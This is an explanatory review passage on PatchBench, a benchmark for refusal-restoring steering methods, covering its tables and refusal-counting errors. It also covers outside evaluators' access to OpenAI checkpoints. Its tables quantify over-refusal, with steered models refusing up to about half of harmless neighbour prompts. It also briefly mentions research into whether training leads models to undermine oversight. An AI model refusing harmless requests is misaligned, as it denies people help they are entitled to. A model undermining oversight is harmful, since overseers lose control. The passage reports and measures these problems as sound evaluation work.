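A repair that restores refusals can also make the model refuse many harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage. Its "patches" are steering methods that act while a model runs, not activations copied between checkpoints, but the same prompts could be useful for testing other repairs.

The dataset contains 400 harmful prompts that models had answered, 50 for each of eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. For each prompt, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its alarming words. A good repair should make the model refuse the harmful prompts and keep answering the harmless ones.

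The team tested four methods on Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B. AST adds a refusal direction on every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the activations match a chosen pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the strength according to a harmfulness signal, and AlphaSteer learns a strength under a constraint meant to preserve ordinary behaviour. These are averages over the four models:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | Change in MMLU, in points |
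|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 |
| AST | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 |

AlphaSteer did the least damage to nearby harmless requests, and CAST did the least to general knowledge. In Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of nearby harmless requests that the model did not refuse by 26.3 points. AlphaSteer also did poorly in Llama, where this share was 73.8%, and most of the losses were among requests with the same structure as the harmful one. The methods also differ in how many harmful prompts they stop, so it would be fairer to compare their damage when they refuse harmful prompts at the same rate.

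The first row shows that the models refused 30.4% of the harmful set without any steering, although they had answered all the original harmful prompts. The set consists mostly of reworded versions of those prompts. In a before-and-after study, a researcher who selects prompts that a model answered and then tests a repair on paraphrases would therefore see refusals rise even if the repair did nothing.

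Neighbours of the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 unrelated prompts. If they come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 500 neighbours in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, that is about 135.

### Errors in counting refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". This counts "I'm sorry to hear that" as a refusal even if the model then gives the requested instructions. It can also miss refusals that are worded differently. If the customer-service model has learned to decline with "That's outside what our team handles", the count would fall even though the model still refuses, and this could be mistaken for a loss of safety. The refusal margin has the same weakness, because it depends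 on a chosen list of opening tokens.

A judge model reads the whole answer, which helps with mixed answers. In one example from Canesse and colleagues' collection, Qwen2.5-14B warned that a request was dangerous and illegal, then gave practical suggestions. Judges also make mistakes. The team's classifier, WildGuard, agreed with the majority verdict of three people on 92.6% of 202 answers. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly counted 4 of the 124 other answers as refusals.

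If s is the share of refusals that a judge detects and f the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Here s is about 0.86 and f is about 0.03. A true refusal rate of 95% would therefore appear as 82%, and a true rate of 5% would appear as 7%, so a 90-point difference would shrink to about 74 points.

The team argues that this bias is the same for every steering method and so doesn't affect how the methods rank. That holds if s and f are the same for each method, but an intervention that changes how a model words its refusals could change s. The estimate of s is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 76% to 92%. When comparing an original and a changed model, researchers can estimate s and f separately for each model by having people label a sample of its answers without knowing which model wrote them.

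### Who can run these tests

Comparing behaviour only requires questioning both models. The other tests require reading or altering their activations, and weight swaps require access to the weights. Open models provide this access. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open post-training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

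Outsiders rarely have such access to the leading closed models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Evaluators who can only question an early checkpoint can compare its behaviour with that of later checkpoints, but not its internal representations.

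On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* include access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. The quoted terms do not mention comparing a model's internal representations before and after a weight change.

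Most of the work described is behavioural. METR can sample answers from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is studying whether training encourages models to undermine oversight, and can query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models and their raw chains of thought, with no right to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

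In a pilot with OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers will have access to internal signals from training and will analyse model internals to monitor training runs, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. This could involve comparing activations across checkpoints. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some of them.

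Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about the extent of Apollo's access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would let Apollo compare activations from two checkpoints.
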